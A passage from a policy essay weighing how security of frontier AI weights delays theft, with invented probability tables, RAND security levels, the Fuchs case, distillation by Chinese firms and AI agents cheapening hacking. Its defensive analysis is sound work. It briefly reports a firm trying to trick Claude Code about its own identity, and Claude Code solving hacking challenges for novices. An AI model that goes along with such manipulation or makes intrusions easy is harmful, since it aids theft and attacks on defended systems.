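where P is how long the protection holds, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack and R is how long the defender takes to respond. Suppose a transfer would take 20 days. If the developer notices on the fifth day and cuts the connection on the sixth, it keeps the model. If it checks its traffic records once a month, the limit may have gained it nothing. Against a thief who stays hidden for as long as the average zero-day attack lasts, even a 200-day transfer is too fast.

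Safe makers have long worked this way. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-15 or TL-30 if it withstands skilled testers with ordinary hand and power tools for 15 or 30 minutes of working time. A burglar with a drill and an hour could open a TL-30 safe, but it is still useful because the owner also buys an alarm and chooses the rating to suit how quickly guards or police can arrive. A safe with no alarm in an empty building gives poor protection at any rating.

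A developer can use Schwartau's rule to choose between security improvements. Cutting detection time from 30 days to five helps as much as making the transfer take 25 days longer, and may inconvenience researchers less. The rule also suits weights better than it suits most secrets. If, as Brown and colleagues assume, part of a model is far less valuable than all of it, a developer that cuts the connection on day 19 of a 20-day transfer still prevents most of the loss. Stopping the theft of an email archive halfway prevents only about half the loss, because each part of the archive is valuable without the rest.

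The comparison with safes makes AI companies' security seem better tested than it is. Underwriters Laboratories attacks safes to measure how long they last. A developer can calculate how long a transfer of its weights would take, but no one has a tested figure for how long its staff would take to detect an intrusion by a top-tier state.

### What defenders could do with the time

Time also has a use outside the company. Before a hostile state or a criminal has the model, other people could

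- find and repair flaws in widely used software with the help of the new model, while attackers still have only weaker ones;
- tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and build up stocks of vaccines and protective equipment;
- study how people might misuse the model, so that police forces and agencies know what to look for;
- negotiate with the rival government, or agree with allies on how to respond to a theft.

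The developer, meanwhile, can delete stray copies of the weights, rebuild the systems an intruder might be hiding in and train a better model.

AISI calls the lag of open models a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. How much defenders can do in four to seven months varies a lot. A software company can write a fix in days, but it also has to get the fix to users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Hospitals and power companies can take months to install a fix. A new vaccine may take years, so a six-month delay helps much less against a pathogen than against a hacking tool.

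Theft is also harder to notice than an open model catching up, because developers announce their open models, while a theft can stay secret. Defenders who wait for news of a theft may start preparing only after the thief has the model. They have to count their time from the day the model finishes training, and assume that they have little left.

### What the theft of the atomic bomb saved

The best-studied theft of a decisive technology is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans first tested it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949.

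A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet atomic programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the saving at one to two years. Both figures depend on estimating how long the work would have taken without espionage. Russian physicists and former intelligence officers argued over them in the 1990s, and each side had an interest in claiming credit. But the physicists could point to a bomb of their own design, tested in 1951, that was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American one.

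A detailed bomb design from the highly secret Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union, a capable rival, perhaps two years, and its programme still took four. The design could not supply uranium, whose shortage Holloway stresses, or the reactors and plants the country had to build to make plutonium.

This supports the view that a strong rival mainly gains time by stealing a model, and that a defence that delays the thief reduces that gain. By the same reasoning, a country whose own developers are six months behind gains about six months by stealing a model already on the market, or somewhat more by stealing an unreleased one.

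Stolen weights are a more serious loss than the secrets Fuchs passed on, for two reasons. Fuchs gave away instructions for building a bomb, whereas a thief who takes weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. A shortage of chips might hold a country back as a shortage of uranium held back Stalin, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A theft of weights is also easier to repeat, since the thief can come back for each new version.

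The case also shows a weakness in the halving formula. Fifty months passed between Fuchs's report and the Soviet test. With h = 6, the design should have lost more than 99 percent of its value by then. The Americans did have better bombs by 1949, but the old design could still destroy a city, and it ended their monopoly. If a frontier model gives a state an ability that stays valuable even when rivals have a better version, as the bomb did, the formula will badly overstate what delay achieves.

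The Fuchs case is closer to an example of failed detection than a test of delay through security, because security at Los Alamos hardly delayed him. He confessed to the British only in January 1950, after the Soviet test. American intelligence had judged in July 1949 that a Soviet bomb was most likely in mid-1953, so officials who planned around that date believed they had almost four years when they had less than two months.

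The value of a delay depends on what happens during it, which people trying to delay a rival usually can't know in advance. If the first Soviet nuclear test had come in 1951 instead of 1949, the Korean War, which began in June 1950, might have started while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. Some historians think the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the invasion of South Korea, while others give more weight to the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea.

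### When a single copy might be enough

The halving formula assumes that the stolen model doesn't improve while the developer builds better ones. A model able to automate AI research, a stronger version of the one Banerjee imagines, would break that assumption, because the thief could use it to build its successor. One successful theft might then be all the thief needs, in which case security that only delayed the theft would have failed.

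This possibility is no longer remote. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use of their standard is at a company approaching fully automated AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI is doing more of the research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

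But months matter more in such a race. A thief who gets the model late starts behind by the length of the delay, and stays that far behind if both sides then improve at the same speed. If progress is twice as fast as before, a three-month delay equals six months of progress at the earlier pace. If it is three times as fast, the same delay equals nine. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated research less than a year away. If that is right, a six-month delay would cover more than half of the remaining time.

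A thief might also improve the model faster than the developer does, for example by skipping safety tests. If the thief improves it 25 percent faster, a delay of d months means the thief catches up 5d months after the developer finished the model. A three-month delay therefore keeps the developer ahead for 15 months, and each further month of delay adds five more. If the thief improves it twice as fast, the thief catches up after 2d months.

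Which of these cases is realistic may depend on whether a shortage of chips would slow AI progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better AI, and asks whether the loop would keep accelerating without more computing power. He thinks a doubling of speed with no sign of a computing bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that one exists. But he thinks a bottleneck could still appear later, because both human and AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. If it does, a state with a stolen model and fewer chips would fall further behind, and the single copy wouldn't be decisive. If it doesn't, the state could keep up using the chips it has, and the developer's only remaining lead might be the one that security had preserved.

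## How many attackers could succeed

If a single stolen copy would let a rival state keep pace permanently, the main concern is whether that state gets one. But many other dangers grow with the number of people who have the model. The impossibility argument is only about the chance of a theft, and security that hardly changes that chance can still greatly reduce the number of thieves.

### The chance of a theft and the number of thieves

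Suppose three top-tier states, 20 other capable state groups and 200 criminal groups might steal a model. The table shows an invented probability that each attacker tries and succeeds within a year.

| | Weak security: chance for each | Weak security: expected thieves | Strong security: chance for each | Strong security: expected thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 top-tier states | 90% | 2.7 | 70% | 2.1 |
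| 20 other state groups | 50% | 10 | 2% | 0.4 |
| 200 criminal groups | 5% | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| All 223 | | 22.7 | | 2.5 |

The expected number of thieves is the average we would see if the same year were repeated many times. Strong security cuts that number by 89 percent.

With strong security, the probability that every attacker fails is 0.3³ × 0.98²⁰, or about 1.8 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 98 percent. With weak security, it is practically 100 percent. The improvement therefore seems to achieve almost nothing if the only question is whether the weights will be stolen.

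The top-tier states account for nearly all of that 98 percent. To bring it down to 50 percent, the developer would have to cut each top-tier state's chance from 70 percent to about 9 percent. But the chance that anyone outside the top tier steals the model has already fallen from near certainty to 33 percent.

The zero for criminals matters a great deal because there are so many criminal groups. If each group had a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, we should expect two to succeed that year, and the chance of at least one success would be 87 percent. Even if each group's chance were 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success would be 18 percent.

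If these chances stay the same for three years and each year is independent, the expected number of thieves rises to 49 with weak security and 4.1 with strong security.

### When the attempts are connected

The expected number of thieves doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, because averages add up either way. The 98 percent does.

Real attempts are connected. A flaw in widely used software, or a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, helps every attacker. Several groups may buy tools from the same supplier. A developer that catches one intruder may close the route that others were using.

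Suppose the severity of the developer's worst flaw determines which groups get in, so that whenever a weaker group succeeds, every stronger group does too. With strong security, there is a 30 percent chance of no theft, a 68 percent chance that exactly the three top-tier states succeed, and a 2 percent chance that all 23 state groups do. The expected number of successful groups is still 2.5, but the chance of any theft falls to 70 percent. With weak security, there is a 10 percent chance of no theft and a 5 percent chance that all 223 groups get the model.

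A shared flaw makes it more likely that no attacker steals the model, but also more likely that a great many do. A developer worried about many attackers succeeding should look first for mistakes that would let every attacker in.

### Who each security level keeps out

This table translates RAND's security levels into groups of attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should add to those kept out | Attackers who still have a real chance |
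|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and hackers attacking at random | Professional hackers and everyone more capable |
| SL2 | Most lone professionals, and gangs making a casual attempt | Determined gangs, insiders and states |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL4 | Most states that can mount only routine operations | Top-tier states |
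| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-tier states | Any top-tier state whose operation gets through anyway |

The weak security in the example roughly matches SL2, and the strong security roughly matches SL4. At SL3, the chances of success might be 90 percent for top-tier states, 40 percent for other state groups and 0.5 percent for criminals, which gives 11.7 expected thieves. On these numbers, moving from SL2 to SL3 mostly stops criminals, and moving from SL3 to SL4 mostly stops states. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so they have yet to achieve much of the second reduction.

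The example leaves out insiders, whose number the developer partly controls. If 500 employees could copy the weights and each had a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one insider theft would be 39 percent. With 30 such employees it would be 3 percent. This is one reason some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most.

There is some evidence that better security does stop criminals from succeeding. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack techniques, including getting an agent hired by the target, likely infeasible for every grade of attacker up to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. OC3 includes both gangs and insiders, and RAND scored it by whichever attacker was best at each technique, so the scores overstate what any one gang could do.

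Eight techniques is not a large difference, though. Weaker attackers can use up to 30 others, at least against an ordinary company, and leaving even one of them unblocked may allow all those attackers to succeed again. Still, RAND's experts agreed much more about attackers up to OC3 than about states, so the drop in the number of criminals who could steal the weights is the best-supported part of the example.

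### How many capable states there are

No public source counts the states that could steal a frontier model. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, sorted 15 countries into three tiers of cyber power. Infosecurity Magazine's *US the Only Top Tier Cyber-power* reports that Russia, China and France were in the second tier and the third included India, Japan, Iran, North Korea and Vietnam.

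This ranking is a poor guide to who could steal weights, because the institute also considered economic strength and international competition. According to Breaking Defense, the institute thought Russia could join the United States only by improving its cyber security, gaining a larger share of the digital market and probably developing better offensive tools. A spy agency doesn't need a large share of the digital market to steal weights. The figure of three top-tier states is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one for an American developer that worries about China, Russia and perhaps one other.

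The number of less capable states is easier to estimate. *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*, the Council on Foreign Relations' announcement of a public database of such attacks, counted 16 countries suspected of sponsoring them. Some of those attacks only defaced websites or overloaded them with traffic, so not all 16 could steal a model.

On the other hand, *Cyber Operations Tracker* (Segal and Grigsby) includes only publicly known incidents. At its launch, the database held nearly 200 incidents since 2005, fewer than the 231 operations that American spy agencies reportedly carried out in 2011 alone. Other countries may have carried out serious hacks that were never reported, and one country may run several groups. So twenty capable state groups is plausible, but if two of them work for the same government, a theft by one may serve both.

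### Whether the weaker attackers are the ones to fear

Cutting the number of thieves from 23 to two or three is a poor result if those two or three would do nearly all the harm. Security experts disagree about whether they would.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should handle states and "rogue actors" differently. States can deter each other by threatening retaliation, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

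Hendrycks and his co-authors think rival states could cooperate over AI chips and model weights as they have on nuclear nonproliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with destruction but shared an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Soviet uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme.

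They therefore want security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who would leak a model for ideological reasons, which is roughly SL3. They consider security against a superpower implausible. It could take years of extreme focus and would drive away foreign researchers. They write that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They find theft by a rival superpower concerning, but think the public release of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse.

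Their worry about terrorists is largely about biological weapons. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, despite limited expertise. A similar group with a capable model might make a pathogen, which could spread far beyond the release site. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a novice with one of those models would have succeeded.

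This kind of danger grows with the number of groups that hold the weights. If each of ten groups has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10 percent.

Whether states can be deterred depends on the act. They clearly still spy. Sutton (2026), testifying for the Pentagon before a committee of the US House of Representatives, spoke of the "undeterred nature" of China's state-sponsored activity in cyberspace. But a government that regularly hacks foreign companies may still be unwilling to release a pathogen, which could kill its own people and provoke a war. The argument made by Hendrycks and his co-authors requires only that states be deterred from acts like releasing a pathogen.

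Even that restraint is incomplete, because a state can use a stolen model for surveillance or hacking without provoking serious retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves warn that AI may make cyberattacks harder to trace, which would weaken deterrence between states too. Their main proposal is for states to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, which requires knowing where those projects are. A stolen model running in an ordinary data centre is harder to spot than a huge new training run.

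The security they recommend, SL3, may be too weak against some of the attackers they fear. They define rogue actors as terrorist groups and small pariah states, and mention that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking. A state like that may well be able to mount OC4 operations, which SL3 isn't designed to stop. If pariah states are as hard to deter as terrorists, the nonproliferation argument supports SL4.

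*Superintelligence Strategy* also gives some support to the view that a rival state is the main danger. It describes how a state with far better AI might gain a "strategic monopoly", for example by finding its rivals' nuclear submarines or stopping their missiles. Such a state might also build a surveillance system that made a dictatorship permanent. A gang with a stolen model could do none of this, because it would lack the chips, the army and the territory.

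However, a rival would not necessarily get that far by stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can use weights immediately, while research know-how lets it build better models if it has the chips and engineers. A top-tier state can use both, but a terrorist group can't train a frontier model, so only the finished weights are worth stealing. Guarding weights but not know-how therefore hinders weak thieves more than strong ones.

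We can use the earlier example to show how much the disagreement matters. We count the harm from one theft by a gang or a lesser state as 1, and assume a theft by a top-tier state does some multiple of that.

| Harm from one top-tier theft | Expected harm, weak security | Expected harm, strong security | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7 | 2.5 | 89% |
| 10 | 47 | 21.4 | 54% |
| 100 | 290 | 210.4 | 27% |

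The reduction is at least 22 percent however large the multiple, because strong security also cuts the number of top-tier thieves from 2.7 to 2.1. Someone who fears only the rival state should therefore still prefer strong security if it is cheap enough. But that case depends almost entirely on the top-tier states' chance of success, the least certain number in the example.

### When a thief passes the model on

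A thief may sell the model, share it with an ally, publish it or lose it to another thief. If every stolen copy soon became public, the chance of at least one theft would be the measure that mattered most, and strong security would achieve little.

Intelligence agencies have lost secrets this way. RAND notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly discovered EternalBlue, a way of breaking into Windows computers, years before the public knew about it. An unidentified group published it in 2017. Within months, other attackers used it in WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and in NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Chinese groups have also obtained NSA hacking methods several times, in one case at least four years before anyone discovered it. A 2017 leak also exposed many of the CIA's tools.

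Stolen weights should be easier to keep secret than hacking tools. An agency has to send a hacking tool to its victim's computer, where somebody may find and copy it, but it can run a stolen model without the files leaving its own servers. The files are also far larger, which makes them harder to copy. However, an agency that wants to use the model widely must give more people and machines access to it, and then it faces the same security problem the developer had.

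States that steal a model also have strong reasons to keep it secret, since passing it on may reveal the theft and help rivals. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that states have little to gain from letting rogue actors get model weights, even if the states are hostile to each other. A state might share a model with a close ally or its own companies, but that would add a few holders, not thousands.

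Criminals have less reason to hold on to a copy. A gang without enough chips to run the model can make money from it only by selling it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that thieves who can't use stolen know-how might sell it to someone with more resources, and the same applies to weights. A state with little chance of stealing a model itself might therefore buy one from a gang, so keeping gangs out also stops states from getting the model this way.

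Buyers of stolen weights have to worry about hidden backdoors. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that developers could announce that they have put backdoors in their weights, whether or not it is true. The seller might have added one too. These doubts should lower the price, but they won't stop an activist who wants to give the model away.

The next table lists the thieves from the example and adds an invented chance that each stolen copy becomes public within the year. It assumes that all thefts and leaks are independent.

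| Chance that a stolen copy becomes public | Chance of a public leak, weak security | Chance of a public leak, strong security |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every thief | 68% | 12% |
| 1% for top-tier states, 5% for other states, 20% for criminals | 92% | 4% |
| 50% for top-tier states, 5% for other states, 20% for criminals | 99% | 73% |

If top-tier states are careful with stolen weights, strong security makes a public leak much less likely, even though theft remains almost certain. The benefit comes mainly from keeping out the many thieves who would be careless with the weights or want to sell them. If top-tier states lose half of what they steal within a year, most of that benefit disappears.

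The American cases suggest the true rate is above zero but well below half. The NSA lost control of EternalBlue, but only after keeping it secret for years. A frontier model that leaked after a similar time would be several generations old.

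## Attackers who take an easier route

The decision rule uses a single cost and a single chance of success, but a real attacker can usually choose between several routes to the same model. Attackers tend to take the cheapest one, especially if their few elite teams are busy elsewhere. Making one route harder therefore raises an attacker's cost only until another route becomes the cheapest.

### Three routes to the same file

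Suppose an attacker can get a model's weights in three ways that are equally likely to succeed: breaking into the developer's main servers, recruiting an employee, or copying a backup that a supplier holds. The table gives invented costs for each route in millions of dollars, including the risk of exposure.

| What the developer has done | Main servers | Employee | Supplier's backup | Attacker's cost |
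|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Strengthened the servers | 200 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Secured the backup | 40 | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Secured the backup and limited employees' access | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| All three | 200 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Strengthening the servers makes attacking them five times as expensive but achieves nothing by itself, because the attacker was never going to take that route. Securing the backup adds 55 to the cost of copying it but only 10 to the attacker's cost, since the attacker switches to recruiting an employee. The work on the servers helps only after the developer has dealt with the other two routes. Even then, it adds only 10 to the attacker's cost, although it adds 160 to the cost of attacking the servers.

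A defense that covers every route avoids this problem. If the developer could add 10 to all three costs, the attacker's cost would rise by the full 10. A limit on outgoing data comes close to covering every route, because it slows both a hacker and a bribed engineer, but it doesn't protect copies that are already outside the building.

The table is too strict in one respect, because an attacker rarely knows in advance which route is easiest and may try several. Suppose three independent routes have a 40, 20 and 10 percent chance of success. An attacker who tries all three has a 57 percent chance of getting the weights. Closing the hardest route lowers that to 52 percent, and closing the easiest lowers it to 28 percent. Improving a route that is already well defended therefore still helps a little, but improving the weakest one helps far more.

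The easiest route also depends on the attacker. An angry employee who already has access to the weights can steal them with almost no effort. A gang can offer a bribe but can't spend years getting its own agent hired, as a state can. Securing the supplier's backup hinders every attacker except the employee, while better vetting of applicants mainly hinders states.

### Insiders, suppliers and spare copies

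Attackers tend to take the easiest route, which is why RAND warned that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company could complete every SL2 measure on RAND's scale and still leave the easiest route open, because those measures are not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

Measures against insiders also work against some outsiders. A hacker who has taken over an engineer's account looks much like a dishonest engineer, so an interface that stops employees from copying the weights hinders both. This makes the SL3 restrictions on employees more useful than they would be if they only hindered dishonest employees.

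A supplier with access to the weights, or to the systems around them, can be an easier target than the developer. At SL3, RAND calls for suppliers to be about as secure as the developer, and for the developer to monitor its whole supply chain, including air conditioners. The contractors who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 never got its weights, but the incident shows how outside relationships can let people bypass strong central defences.

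Spare copies accumulate because a company needs its weights in many places. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, the service offered to the public, and customers' own machines. Any of these can leave behind a backup or an abandoned test version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that poorly secured extra copies of data played a part in breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and Heathrow Airport. Deleting an unneeded copy is unusually good value because it removes a route entirely instead of making it harder to use. Most other routes can't be removed, and strengthening many of them at once is expensive.

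### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who wants a capable model, but not necessarily this one, can also download an open model or train their own. Or they can distil a closed model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation requires access to the closed model but not to its weights.

The most detailed official account of distillation is the September 2026 advisory by three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers.

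According to the agencies, the firms were after particular skills:

- DeepSeek sought reasoning, legal and writing skills, and the ability to act as an agent.
- Moonshot AI sought software engineering and mathematics, and used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.
- Alibaba sought software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation.
- MiniMax sought step-by-step reasoning and coding, and even tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.
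- StepFun sought coding and agentic skills for its Step 4 model.
- Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, as well as data from Claude Opus.

The agencies say that distillation gives such firms "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs, but their summary doesn't quantify either saving. They call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek also excluded earlier research and experiments from the figure, and that analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

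The dates in the advisory can't all be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025 and well after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used those two models for later versions. The agencies say only that the Chinese state was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this does not mean the state directed them. It also reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations and that none of the six firms responded to requests for comment.

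### How much distillation can replace

The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' development, "not merely a supplement". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, is more doubtful in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to an earlier accusation by Anthropic. Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Lambert thought DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated that the other two firms had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training, but he did not consider this data a crucial factor in their models' abilities.

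His main reason is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Most of the computing goes into generating those attempts, and they have to come from the model being trained, so another company's answers can't replace them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and says the major gains in ability come from the reinforcement learning that follows.

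Some leading Chinese developers have about a tenth of the computing power of their American rivals. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guessed from admittedly patchy evidence that distillation narrows that gap several-fold without closing it. Smaller copies also perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1 percent and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8 percent. A buyer who wants one narrow skill can save much more than one who wants everything the original can do.

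The White House drew a similar conclusion in an April 2026 memo, in which its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Asia Times). Yet they can come close. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and came third on an independent index. However, Moonshot chose those 35 benchmarks, and even with distillation it had to train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

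A distiller also can't query models that the developer keeps for internal use, and it receives only the answers that the developer's filters let through. A thief with the weights has neither restriction. The developer can close suspicious accounts and, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers, although honest customers it wrongly suspected would also get worse answers. Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models.

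### Stealing the know-how

Another substitute is the knowledge of how to build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work on weights to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

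Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and many employees need it for their work. A limit on outgoing data that would hold back terabytes of weights for months can't stop someone from describing an idea over dinner. Even a very valuable idea, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, can be compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

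The study drew on 20 experts and a workshop in May 2025. It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Thirty-eight come from the earlier framework, some with changes, and six are new:

- former employees who take knowledge with them,
- conversations designed to draw out secrets,
- surveillance from outside a building,
- surveillance devices inside it,
- looking over someone's shoulder,
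- poisoned training data that makes a model leak insights later.

The experts judged several attack vectors feasible even for amateurs, mostly because these exploit carelessness rather than a lack of technology. The experts worried most about human spying, including through employees who give something away without realising it.

The study also defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the five grades of attack. These levels are in addition to suitable protection for the weights.

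| Level | Operations to withstand | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1 | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models |
| ISL2 | OC2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | OC3 | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, screening of new hires |
| ISL4 | OC4 | Encryption between compartments, soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
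| ISL5 | OC5 | No remote work on insights, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at only level 2. If attackers take the easiest route, the insights would then be the obvious target for a state with plenty of chips and engineers. The choice would still be sensible against a gang, which can't do much with a training recipe except sell it.

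Even a well-equipped rival needs time to turn know-how into a model. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced in only seven months from limited public information. The copier then needs perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so whatever they learn from others hasn't spared them most of the research.

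### Does the detour show that security fails or works?

The use of these substitutes could mean that guarding the weights is futile, because a rival can get much the same abilities by distilling the model or learning how to build one. It could also mean that security is working, and that rivals go to this trouble because they can't easily get the weights.

The decision rule can also cover an attacker who distils a model and tries to steal it. Such an attacker should count only the value the weights would add to what it can get without them. In the invented example, theft was worthwhile if the weights were worth more than about 917 to the attacker with weak security, or about 3,833 with stronger security. The table applies those thresholds to an attacker who values the weights at 10,000 and has already distilled the model.

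| Value of the distilled model | What the weights would add | Weak security | Stronger security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 500 | No theft | No theft |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | Theft | No theft |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | Theft | Theft |

If the distilled model is nearly as good as the original, the first reading is right, at least for this attacker, and stronger security changes nothing. If the distilled model is worth 7,000, stronger security prevents a theft. Without the distilled model, this attacker would have attempted the theft under either level of security, so a good substitute can make theft both easier to deter and less harmful. If the distilled model is poor, the attacker will distil the original and also steal its weights.

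On present evidence, distillation doesn't make weight security futile. Attackers who distill a model remain months behind it, need a large training effort, and can't copy unreleased models. A group that wants a frontier model's full abilities but can't train a large model itself gains little from distillation. Its practical options are still to steal the weights or download published ones.

The opposite reading is also weakly supported. Large-scale querying of closed models suggests that these firms lacked the weights, but not that security was the reason. Companies distil because it is cheap. Beren says that Chinese labs prefer it to paying human experts for data, and that Beren's own employer, the developer Zyphra, does the same. Lambert sees it as a way to get round a shortage of chips, since getting access to a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.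 Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* blames a shortage of data instead. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, even though OpenAI gives away that model's weights.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's security is reportedly at or just below SL3, which is another reason not to give it much credit here. The Chinese state probably had a fair chance of stealing weights to supply these six firms, and it may not have tried.

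Better evidence would come from watching how attackers respond when one route becomes harder. If a developer moved from SL3 to SL4 and distillation of its models then increased, some attackers had probably been relying on theft or hoping to. If developers made distillation much harder and attempts to steal the weights then increased, distillation had been substituting for theft. Records of an intruder who tried to reach the weights, failed and then turned to distillation would be more direct evidence, but only the developers and intelligence agencies are likely to have them.

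Testing distilled models would help settle how much more an attacker gains by stealing the original weights. If a distilled model matched the original on private tests of skills its makers had not specifically targeted, that would support the view that securing the weights is futile. But if it did well only on popular benchmarks, attackers would still have good reason to steal the weights.

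## What happens when AI makes attacks cheap

Breaking into a well-defended company has usually taken rare skill, and much of the cost-raising argument depends on that. A gang without good hackers can't attempt the theft, and a state with only a few elite teams has to choose its targets carefully. In 2026 AI models began doing work that used to require experienced hackers, at prices an amateur could pay.

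### RAND's hacking challenges, tried again

In an earlier study, RAND tested whether AI chatbots help people hack. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and retrieves hidden text as proof. The participants ranged from novices to technical people with some security background. They had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

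In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person supervising did little beyond dealing with stuck processes.

The retest used newer models and let them act by themselves instead of advising a person, so it can't show which change mattered more. An attacker can use both, though. One result was also easier to achieve than it should have been, because a model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target. Sperisen and colleagues think this could happen in real networks too, in which case a badly cleaned-up break-in would help the next attacker.

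Nobody was defending these practice systems, so the retest is mostly evidence about neglected systems. It suggests that novices can exploit many unpatched systems, or soon will be able to. A developer at SL3 should have few such systems, but an attacker needs to find only one.

### Zero Energy

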